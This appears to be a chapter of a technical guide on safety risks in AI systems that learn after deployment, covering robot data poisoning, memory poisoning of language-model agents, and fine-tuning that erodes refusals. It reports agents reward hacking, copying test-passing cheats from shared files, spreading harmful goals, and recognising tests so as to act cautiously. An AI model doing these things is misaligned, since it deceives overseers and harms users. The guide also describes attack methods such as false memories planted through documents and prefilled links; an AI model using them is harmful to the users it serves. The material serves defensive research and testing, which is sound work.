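Reports of attacks on robots and vehicles can be hard to interpret because many involve a fixed system that someone has merely deceived. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that use one model to see, follow instructions and move. It separates attacks during training, such as poisoned demonstrations, from attacks during use, such as a printed patch that confuses the robot's camera or a false instruction that makes the robot freeze.

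A patch does not change the weights of a robot that does not learn after deployment. Once someone removes the patch, the robot works as before, although any injury it has already caused may be permanent. But if the operator later trains the robot on recordings of that day, the patch can have a lasting effect. Li and colleagues list continuous learning across fleets of robots among the open problems.

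By this standard, Timber Hill's program was deceived, because its rule stayed the same and its prices came down as the traders sold their shares back. The film recommender was retrained, because it kept avoiding the better films long after the last fake rating. Jun, Zeng, Rakhsha and their colleagues attacked simulated learners. Their results are good evidence that such attacks can work, but they don't show how often anyone carries them out against real robots, vehicles or trading systems.

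An operator can check which kind of failure has occurred by restoring the original conditions and watching what the system does. If its behaviour returns to normal at once, the operator needs to fix how the system perceives or responds to its surroundings. If the failure persists, the operator also has to undo what the system has learned.

### A test plan

Before release, the operator should list everything the system observes and, for each item, work out who can change it, what they would gain, and how large a change would reverse a decision. For the delivery robot, part of the list might look like this:

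| What the robot observes | Who can change it | What they might gain | Change that reverses the choice of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockages on the short route | Anyone in the square | Robots in quiet streets, where theft is easier | From 30% to above 35% |
| Blockages on the long route | Anyone in the back streets | The same | From 10% to below 6% |
| Reward for the short route | Customers, or people with fake accounts | The same, or fewer robots in the square | From 10 to below 9.6 |
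| Stops in the square | Staff, or anyone who can reach the button | Fewer robots in the square | Above 20% of visits with Sarsa; no effect with Q-learning if the log is right |

The second row shows that an attacker could succeed by making a helpful change. A thief who cleared bins and bicycles out of the back streets would make the long route more attractive, and probably nobody would complain. The last row uses the values from the stopping example, in which the square is worth 10 and the long route 8.

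The operator can then compare the effort each attack takes with what the attacker would gain. If the robot makes 200 trips a day by the short route, a thief needs just over 10 extra blockages a day at first, and fewer once the robot has changed its behaviour. One stolen parcel could easily be worth that much effort. An attack on a decision with a wider margin would take more. If the reward for the long route were only 6, for example, its average would be 5.4, and the thief would have to block the robot on more than 77 per cent of its trips through the square.

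These calculations describe the best policy once the robot has learned it, so the operator should also run the attacks, first in simulation and then under supervision. The testers should be able to watch the system and adjust their approach. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) found that attackers who did this, estimating what data to expect as they went along, could do nearly as well as attackers who already knew. Attackers who planned several steps ahead also did much better than those who took the best immediate step. A test that repeats a fixed list of attacks could therefore make the system look safer than it is.

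After each attack, the testers should stop interfering and measure how long the system takes to recover. A robot that returns to the short route within a day has a much smaller problem than one that stays away for months because it no longer tries the square.

If an attack is easy and the attacker stands to gain a lot, the operator can keep a small, steady amount of exploration, check blockages against a source that people in the square can't influence, or require a person to approve any lasting change of route. It can also make the reward account for the missing harm, for instance by counting stolen parcels. If none of these is practical, the operator should keep the robot's choice of route fixed and let it learn only things that outsiders have little reason to change, such as how to steer around a kerb.

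## Limiting what agents store and pass on

The delivery robot keeps what it learns as numbers, while agents built on language models mostly keep it as text in a memory store. This text can change what an agent does even though its weights stay the same. The store may hold facts about the user, records of past tasks, skills (written procedures for a type of task) and tools (small programs the agent has written or downloaded).

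### One note from writing to reuse

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices reads in a supplier's email that the company now sends copies of all its invoices to an outside address. The claim is false, but the agent saves it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. The email may include an instruction to remember the claim. The developer may have told the agent to save anything useful, and the claim looks useful. The conversation may grow so long that the agent replaces it with a summary and keeps that. Or the agent may finish the task and turn the steps it took, including the extra copy, into a skill.

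Agents often drop the source of a claim when they save it. An agent might save the supplier's claim as "The company copies invoices to this address", which reads like a fact from the company itself. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares this to the "sleeper effect" in psychology, in which a claim keeps influencing people after they forget that it came from an unreliable source.

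A week later, someone asks the agent to send an invoice. The software searches the store for related notes, or loads all of them, and adds the false claim to the prompt. The agent sends the extra copy, then records that it sent the invoice and the copy as usual. The store now holds two notes that support the practice, and the second comes from the agent's own work.

This can also go wrong without anyone lying. If the company really had wanted copies, but only during a March audit, a summary that left out the month would have had the same effect.

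### Harm without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four routes by which an agent can change itself for the worse: its weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task). Safety declined through all four. Changes to weights fall under the testing of updates, but the other three routes require no change to the model.

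For the memory route, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a standard set of real software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

| | Refused | Produced the harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
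| With its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its strategies, described as references only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

In the remaining cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. As the last row shows, simply telling the agent that its memories were for reference and that it must decide independently restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. The strategies came from ordinary software repairs, so nobody had planted anything harmful in them. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. The comparison can't show whether particular strategies caused the decline or whether any prompt full of coding advice would have done so.

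A single experience can also make an agent unsafe. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's rate of unsafe answers was steady until about round 60, then suddenly rose. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. This is reward hacking without any change to the model's weights, because the agent stored the link between refunds and ratings as a memory. The details in that memory were all true, so a check for false information would not have caught it.

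Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. With these histories in the prompt, leading models often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even against the interests of the user or the company. Several did so in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none did without the histories. Describing the histories as references lowered the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figures measure how strongly agents follow a misleading record but not how often real work produces one.

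To test how safely agents reuse their own tools, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack a harmless archive, and could save the program it wrote to do so. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a trap. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. In about half of those cases the saved tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the checks that the new task needed. Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most careful model rejected only 7 per cent of them. When it was told to assess each project's safety before adopting it, it rejected 69 per cent.

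The workflow result is surprising because the new workflow looked harmless. After 20 rounds of automatic improvement on coding problems, the agent wrote three answers to each request and picked the best. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and for harmful requests the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

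### Planting a false memory

An outsider can exploit the same process. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only a document or web page that the user asks an assistant to read. The attacker can't see or edit the memory store, doesn't know the model's weights and takes no part in later conversations. The attack works only if the assistant saves a false memory from that text, retrieves it later and acts on it.

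The table shows some results for memories meant to change an agent's behavior, such as how it handles files. The last two columns cover later tasks on a related subject. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these separately by placing the false memory in the store.

| Model | Saved the memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
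| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude was protected almost entirely at the first step, when memories are saved. Once a false memory was in the store, Claude acted on it more often than not. Memories about the user's opinions and preferences were easier to plant, and GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of them. When the later task was unrelated to the planted memory, the software retrieved it in at most 18 per cent of cases. An attack is therefore most likely to work when the false memory concerns a subject that the user is sure to raise again.

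Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These figures confirm that real products are vulnerable, but they overstate how often a typical attempt would succeed because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

An agent's vulnerability to false memories depends on the design of its memory store as well as on the model. Dash and colleagues attacked two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that ran on the same model. The attacker controlled only outside content. The attacks got a false entry into OpenClaw's memory 34 per cent of the time and into Hermes's 67 per cent. In a later session on a related subject, those entries influenced OpenClaw 17 per cent of the time and Hermes 65 per cent. Over both steps, the attacks succeeded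 about 5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw and 43 per cent against Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, which helps it remember useful things but also helps an attacker. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to.

Most such experiments start with a nearly empty store, which favours the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool result through five memory systems. When the store was first filled with about 50 ordinary conversations, the poison had to compete with other notes and affected fewer later tasks in every system. In Letta, it had no effect. In Memora, it affected only about 5 per cent of later tasks, but those tasks were spread over 45 per cent of the runs. An operator who samples a few tasks from each run could easily miss such an attack.

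### Companies that plant their own recommendations

Businesses already use this technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of email traffic for links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. It found 50 different requests, from 31 companies, that tried to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies spanned more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and many hid the request behind a button that offered to summarise a page. Free software for making such buttons helped the practice spread.

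The companies needed only one click from the assistant's user, and no access to the assistant itself. Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. It says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The case is good evidence that ordinary companies try to plant memories, but we can infer little from it about how many users they have influenced.

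A link of this kind also gets around an obvious defence, which is for the assistant to save only what its user tells it and ignore instructions in documents. The link puts the company's words into the user's own message box, so the assistant receives them as the user's request.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When several agents share a store, one agent can learn from another's mistakes and repeat them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

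Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat does not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents do seem to treat acceptance as permission, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But a file containing a cheat also shows agents how to get past the test, even if the cheat was rejected.

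Most of the effect ended with the session. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70 per cent of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

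However, the shared file is also a form of memory, so any new agent that opens it can copy the cheat even if earlier agents have forgotten it. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a permanent shared memory would have lasting effects.

The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found an earlier Claude model much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats. The same study found that agents built on small open models could pass cheating on to stronger commercial ones, so giving important work to a stronger model does not isolate it from the weaker agents around it.

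*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models such spread like an epidemic, with separate rates for how often an agent invents a harmful shortcut, how often others adopt it, and how often an affected agent corrects itself. Suppose each cheat reaches six other agents before somebody removes it. If 10 per cent of them copy it, each cheat leads to 0.6 new ones on average, and cheating soon dies out. If 40 per cent copy it, each leads to 2.4, and cheating spreads until few honest agents are left. An operator can bring this average below 1 by making agents less likely to copy cheats, letting fewer agents read each entry, or removing bad entries sooner.

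### The forecast that goals will spread

Some researchers expect shared memory to spread goals as well as habits. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI system with mostly good motives might adopt a harmful long-term goal in rare circumstances, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. Tests before release could miss this because it is rare. The system would then have a reason to recruit other copies of itself, since more copies can do more to achieve the goal. It could already do this through shared files and messages, and shared memories or weight updates may give it more ways later.

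Redwood Research forecasts that this is the most likely way for AI systems to start working consistently against their developers in the near future, but considers it "still quite unlikely" with current systems because they are not reliable, stealthy or far-sighted enough.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give agents harmful goals. A later, ordinary agent carried out the goal from its memory in 58 per cent of runs, or 18 per cent when the prompt described only values. This shows that agents can pass on a harmful goal through notes, but not that they would acquire one without such a prompt.

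Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found more resistance. They gave one of six coding agents a belief and instructions to spread it, which they had refined by trial and error. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread among agents built on five of the six models they compared, while a belief that AI should dominate humans spread with only three. Beliefs of either kind rarely spread far when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. They call the risk "real but currently limited". Their warning concerned ideas from elsewhere, though, and an agent may be less suspicious of notes that appear to be its own.

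### Notes compared with weight changes

An operator who wants an agent to learn can often choose between storing experience as notes and training it into the weights.

| | Note in a memory store | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A person can read it | A person can only test its effects |
| Removal | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Restore an earlier version and lose what it has learned since |
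| Who is affected | Agents that load the note | Everyone who uses that version |
| Copying | As easy as copying text | Requires a copy of the weights or further training |

Notes are easier to control on the first two counts, and the operator can check their influence by repeating a request with the store switched off. Their disadvantage, shown in the last row, is that a bad note can pass to other agents in an ordinary message.

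Reading notes also has limits. The refund memory was accurate and would have looked harmless. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought Virus* that one agent could spread a bias through a network of six agents with text that had no apparent connection to the bias, so a reviewer looking for suspicious statements would have found none. The bias weakened as it spread but did not disappear.

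Deletion is also hard because agents write new notes under the influence of old ones. Yang and colleagues separated the original poisoned entries from those that appeared later, and examined the later sessions in which a memory system retrieved any poison. With a simple attack, between 18 and 40 per cent of these sessions, depending on the system, included at least one later poisoned entry. With attacks tailored to each system, the range was 37 to 63 per cent. In those sessions, deleting only the original entries would have left some poison behind. The problem grows when agents share a store, because a deletion must reach every copy derived from the deleted item, in every agent that read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls this the acute open problem of shared memory.

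Even deleting the note completely cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending invoices to a stranger. If the operator later trains the model on records of those sessions, the note's effects can pass into the weights, where nobody can delete them separately.

### Choosing what to keep and share

The easiest limit is to store less. An agent that processes invoices needs to save suppliers' names and payment terms, but not general advice from emails. The difference between OpenClaw and Hermes suggests that many attacks would be prevented if agents followed a narrow rule about what to save and searched their memory only when the task required it. But these agents would also forget some things their users wanted them to remember.

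The software should label each remaining note with its source, and the model should not be able to alter the label. Dash and colleagues recommend such records so that an agent can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources. If text arrives through a link, the label should name the link as the source, not the user. A summary should inherit the label of its least trusted source. Otherwise, a single rewrite can make the supplier's claim look like the agent's own conclusion. If the software also records which notes were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one, the operator can trace and delete everything that may derive from a bad entry.

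Giving each user a separate memory store keeps a false memory in one store from reaching other users. It also means a correction from one user won't help the others. Many operators will want agents to keep notes private by default and pass a few of them to a shared store after review.

That review should not depend on a single automatic filter. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors, and the best caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained explicit instructions but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like ordinary facts. Das and colleagues found that harmful goals spread in 71 per cent of runs without an AI auditor and 34 per cent with one. When they removed the memory tool instead, agents left notes in ordinary files, and the goals still spread in 11 per cent of runs. The operator therefore has to review every place where an agent can leave text for another, including shared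 code.

Review should come before work is marked as accepted, because acceptance is hard to reverse. In one of Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate gave a warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the shared file showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected work out of the shared file also seems sensible, although Vaid has not yet tested this. Reviewers of skills and tools should read the code, run it on hostile inputs, and check it again before an agent uses it for a new kind of task.

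Expiry dates limit the harm from anything the review misses. In most of the systems Yang and colleagues tested, the poison's influence faded over dozens of sessions, but in Letta, when the store started empty, it still affected about 15 per cent of tasks after more than 30 sessions. An expiry date works only if copies inherit it. If notes last 30 days but the agent rewrites its summary every 20, and each rewrite starts a new 30 days, a false claim copied from one summary to the next never expires. A person needs to confirm facts that must last, such as an allergy, at each renewal.

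Finally, the agent should treat retrieved text as evidence about the world, not as an order. Wording alone only partly achieves this, as the partial recovery in Shao and colleagues' experiment showed. Pulipaka and colleagues also got uneven results when they marked outside text as untrusted and told models not to form memories from it. The rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false memories about users fell from 99.8 to 4.6 per cent, but GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 99.4 to 69.6 per cent.

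A firmer method is to limit what an agent can do on the basis of its memory. The invoice agent's software could let notes influence how the agent words a message but accept new recipients only from a list that staff maintain. The false claim might still appear in the prompt, and the agent might still try to send the copy, but the software would block the message.

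## Testing each update and keeping a way back

An operator can delete a bad note or block a payment to an unknown address. A change in a model's weights is harder to contain, because it can affect any answer the model gives. If a system learns by changing its weights, its operator has to keep testing it and save earlier versions to return to.

### Why test results expire

Developers normally test one version of a model and release that same version, but a model that keeps learning after release can become different from the one they tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some users argue when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have a good reason for asking, such as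 testing their own company's defences. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Six months later, the original test report no longer describes the version in use.

Testing more often helps, but CodeBot could learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. The operator can reduce this risk by switching off learning during tests and keeping test prompts out of the training data.

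CodeBot is a thought experiment. The best evidence that ordinary learning can weaken safety comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect safety training as well as skills, because the same weights hold both.

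Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its old task is to refuse dangerous requests, and its loss on that task is u², so the old loss starts at 0. Its loss on a new task is (u + v − 1)². Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, because they affect the new loss equally, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The new loss is then 0, but the old loss has risen to 0.25. Both losses would be 0 if u were 0 and v were 1. Training doesn't reach that solution because the new loss doesn't measure performance on the old task.

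### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples, for less than $0.20, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its safety, though less severely. The researchers suggested catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless as possible causes.

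Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests. It complied with 34 to 59 per cent after brief training on general instructions or coding exercises, and with up to 84 per cent when the training could change all of its weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that compliance in models that process sound rose from single digits to as much as 87 per cent, although the researchers had specially selected the harmless training recordings.

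An operator can't reliably predict how much an update will damage a model's safety by looking at the training data. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on maths problems left refusals almost unchanged in most models but raised harmful compliance in one, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Versions of the same model trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to 26 points. Llama-3.1-8B still refused after training on the maths problems in these experiments, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in the same model after training on the same problems. The operator therefore has to test the exact version it plans to release, because a good result from another version trained with the same data and method may not carry over.

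Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe still separated them almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the activity for the two kinds had moved closer together, especially in the versions that had lost the most refusals. The models had kept the information that a request was harmful, but it led to a refusal less often, so retraining them to recognise harmful requests would probably not fix the problem.

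The Oxford initiative hopes that operators will one day check the internal mechanisms behind refusals after every update, to catch damage before it shows in behaviour. The probe results give this idea some support, but an operator who read the probe only at the end of the request would have seen no change, even in a version that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests.

Several updates in a row can do much more damage than one. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. They scored its safety out of 100, based on refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

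| After training on | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 |
| Law | 61.5 |
| Programming | 43.6 |
| Finance | 32.7 |
| Science | 24.9 |

The order of the first three subjects made little difference. Llama-2 is a small model from 2023, and each update trained it on 5,000 examples three times, so smaller updates to a newer model might do less harm. But a single test after the medical training would have given little indication of how far the score would eventually fall.

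### A release procedure

For a model that many users share, the operator can put every update through the same five steps:

1. **Collect the data.** Record where each example came from and which version of the system was in use at the time. Filter out suspicious examples.
2. **Train a candidate.** Do this on a separate copy that users can't reach, and save the settings and data along with the new weights.
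3. **Run fixed and fresh tests.** The fixed tests use the same prompts every time, so the operator can compare results across versions. The fresh tests use new prompts, drawn from recent use and newly discovered attacks.
4. **Release the candidate to a small share of users.** Choose them at random and leave everyone else on the current version.
5. **Widen the release or withdraw it.** Decide on the limits before seeing the results, so that nobody can relax them to save a promising candidate.

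In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) likewise recommend both a permanent set of test cases and a fresh one. Fixed tests become less informative as the operator keeps using them to choose between candidates. Suppose an operator trains 20 equally good candidates, each with a 90 per cent chance of handling any given prompt correctly, and picks the one that scores best on 1,000 prompts. If their mistakes are independent, the winner will score about 91.8 per cent on average, and the extra 1.8 points will be luck.

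Candidate updates can also become too specialised to the tests. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly edit their own prompts, tools and memory while the underlying model stays frozen. The method limits how many edits a candidate can combine and rejects edits that seem to suit only one benchmark. Even with these limits, the gains reached 14.1 points on the tests that guided the edits but at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks. Limiting the edits also makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

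The small release limits the harm from anything the tests miss. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and a candidate raises the rate of unsafe answers from 1 to 3 per cent. A full release would cause 2,000 extra unsafe answers a day, while a release to 1 per cent of users would cause 20. The small release also shows how people react to the candidate, which tests on old data can't show. But few ordinary users make dangerous requests, so it provides little evidence of how well the candidate refuses them. It can miss a fault that users like, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update.

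### How many prompts a test needs

A small test can easily miss a serious decline. Let p₁ be the rate of unsafe answers in the old version and p₂ the rate in the new one. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, counting false alarms in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of the given size. For a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 764 prompts per version.

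| Rise in unsafe answers | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 3% | about 764 |
| From 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| From 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| From 1% to 1.2% | about 42,600 |

Even with enough prompts, the test will miss one in five real changes of that size and wrongly show a change for one in 20 updates that changed nothing. The formula assumes a separate sample of prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same prompts usually makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences between the prompts then affect the result less.

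Severe failures need a separate count because a few among thousands of successes may barely change the average. Even if a version makes no fatal errors in 764 prompts, its true rate of fatal errors could plausibly be as high as 3/764, or about 0.4 per cent.

### Comparing versions

Two versions can have the same failure rate and still behave differently. Suppose each gives unsafe answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts, but not to the same 20. Both have a rate of 2 per cent, although 40 requests now have a different outcome. To reveal such changes, Abbas and colleagues measure the share of cases on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

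D(t, t+1) = Pr[g(t)(x) ≠ g(t+1)(x)]

Here x is a request, and g(t)(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action. In the example, D is 4 per cent if the versions treat the other 960 prompts alike and we count safe and unsafe answers as different outcomes.

A high D is not necessarily bad, because the new version may have corrected old mistakes. D is mainly useful for choosing which cases staff should read. It also misses any change within one type of outcome. If the old version recommended 5 mg of a drug and the new one recommends 50 mg, both count as answers and D stays at zero, so the operator also has to check whether the answers are correct. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the operator should also run the old version twice to see how often its results differ.

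Comparing each candidate only with the version it would replace is a more serious problem, because small losses can add up. Suppose the operator accepts candidates that score up to 0.5 points below the current version on a safety test, and each update lowers the score by 0.2 points. Every candidate passes, but after 50 updates the score has fallen by 10 points. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, 50 updates would take less than 11 days.

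The operator can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a reference version, a fixed version that has passed the full set of tests. If the rule allows a total loss of at most 1 point from the reference, the sixth update fails. Accumulated losses are also easier to detect because they are larger. Detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 1 to 1.2 per cent takes about 42,600 prompts per version, but detecting a rise from 1 to 11 per cent takes only about 85. D can also add up over successive updates. If 1 per cent of outcomes change at each of 50 updates, as many as half may differ from the reference version's, or almost none if later changes reverse earlier ones.

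A reference version eventually becomes outdated, and the operator has to approve a new one. If each new reference can score a point lower than the last, the slow decline starts again. A minimum score that doesn't change with the reference prevents this.

### Restraining the update

An operator can also change how the system learns, so that candidates are less likely to fail. The example with two weights shows how the main methods work.

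Smaller steps make each update less disruptive. But if training continues long enough, u and v still end up at 0.5, so performance on the old task drops just as much. Smaller steps also slow adaptation. In the earlier example where the right answer changed from 0 to 1, cutting the step from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the total loss from about 50 to about 500. Stopping early is not reliably safe either. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training.

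A penalty discourages the weights from leaving the reference version. The training loss becomes

new loss + λ Σ F(i) · (θ(i) − θ_ref(i))²

where θ(i) is one of the weights, θ_ref(i) is its value in the reference version, λ sets the strength of the penalty and F(i) measures how much that weight matters to the old task. If the operator treats all weights as equally important and sets λ and every F(i) to 1, u and v both stop at one third. Both losses are then 0.11, so the model has kept more of its old skill but has not fully learned the new task. A method called elastic weight consolidation estimates F(i) separately for each weight. Here it would penalise only changes to u, and training would find u = 0 and v = 1.

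Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, which adds u² back to the loss and leads to the same solution. The operator has to store the old data, which may raise privacy problems, and keep it up to date. An online shop that replays last year's conversations might teach its assistant a refund policy the shop no longer uses.

Another option is to keep some components fixed. In the example, holding u at 0 means that only v can learn. The Oxford initiative suggests separating stable parts, which hold safety behaviour, from parts that learn. Current models have no such division, but an operator can put a frozen filter around a learning model. The filter will keep what it learned in training, but it will not adapt to new attacks until its developers update it.

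SafeAnchor protects directions in the space of weights instead of whole components. It uses 500 examples of good behaviour to find the combinations of weight changes that would affect that behaviour most. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions and g is the gradient for the new task, the strict version of the method trains with

g − VVᵀg

which removes the part of the update that lies along the protected directions. The full method relaxes this rule where safety seems to depend less on the weights. It also adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to safety prompts, and it trains again on safety examples if refusals fall more than 5 per cent below their original rate.

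Guo and colleagues compared several methods over the first three updates. The original model scored 91.4 for safety and 38.2 on the new tasks. The last column shows how much of the improvement from unrestrained training each method lost.

| Method | Safety score | New-task score | Improvement given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 43.6 | 62.7 | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 13% |
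| Replay, with 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 7% |
| Strictly protected directions | 79.6 | 58.3 | 18% |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 5% |

Elastic weight consolidation did surprisingly little for safety, likely because researchers designed penalties and replay to preserve skills at particular tasks rather than alignment, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). The paper proposes selecting training examples by the gradients they produce and leaving out the most damaging ones, though the model then also misses whatever else it would have learned from them.

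SafeAnchor did best, but its safety score still fell by about 2 points per update, reaching 81.6 after five. This is possibly because its penalty compares each new version with the previous one, so it allows a slow decline that a fixed reference would reveal. Guo and colleagues tested only models with about 7 billion weights. No method can avoid a trade-off when the old and new tasks need different values for the same weight. For example, if the loss on the new task were (u − 1)², any improvement on it would weaken the model's refusals.

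### Testing whole histories

These procedures test a system after it has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also study the trajectories its behaviour could take. They propose running many copies of the system through long periods of simulated use in isolated environments called sandboxes. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its next task. They would pause learning at regular intervals to test the system.

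Evaluators might run 100 copies of CodeBot through six simulated months, varying how many users argue with refusals. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to unsafe behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it. Evaluators could also use records of these runs to train a monitor that predicts how a system will behave after a given series of inputs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that two features of learning systems could make this plan fail. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. Suppose the difference between a sandbox copy and the real system doubles every 10 updates. A difference of 0.001 would grow to about 1 after 100 updates, and measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 updates. Nobody knows whether deployed systems behave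 like this, but the 26-point differences between random seeds show that small details of training can have large effects.

The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and which one it settles into may depend on its history. If 5 per cent of ordinary histories lead to a dangerous pattern, 20 sandbox runs have a 36 per cent chance of missing it, and evaluators need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker could search for such a history, so even a very rare one could matter. Sandbox runs can reveal a danger, but no number of them can rule it out.

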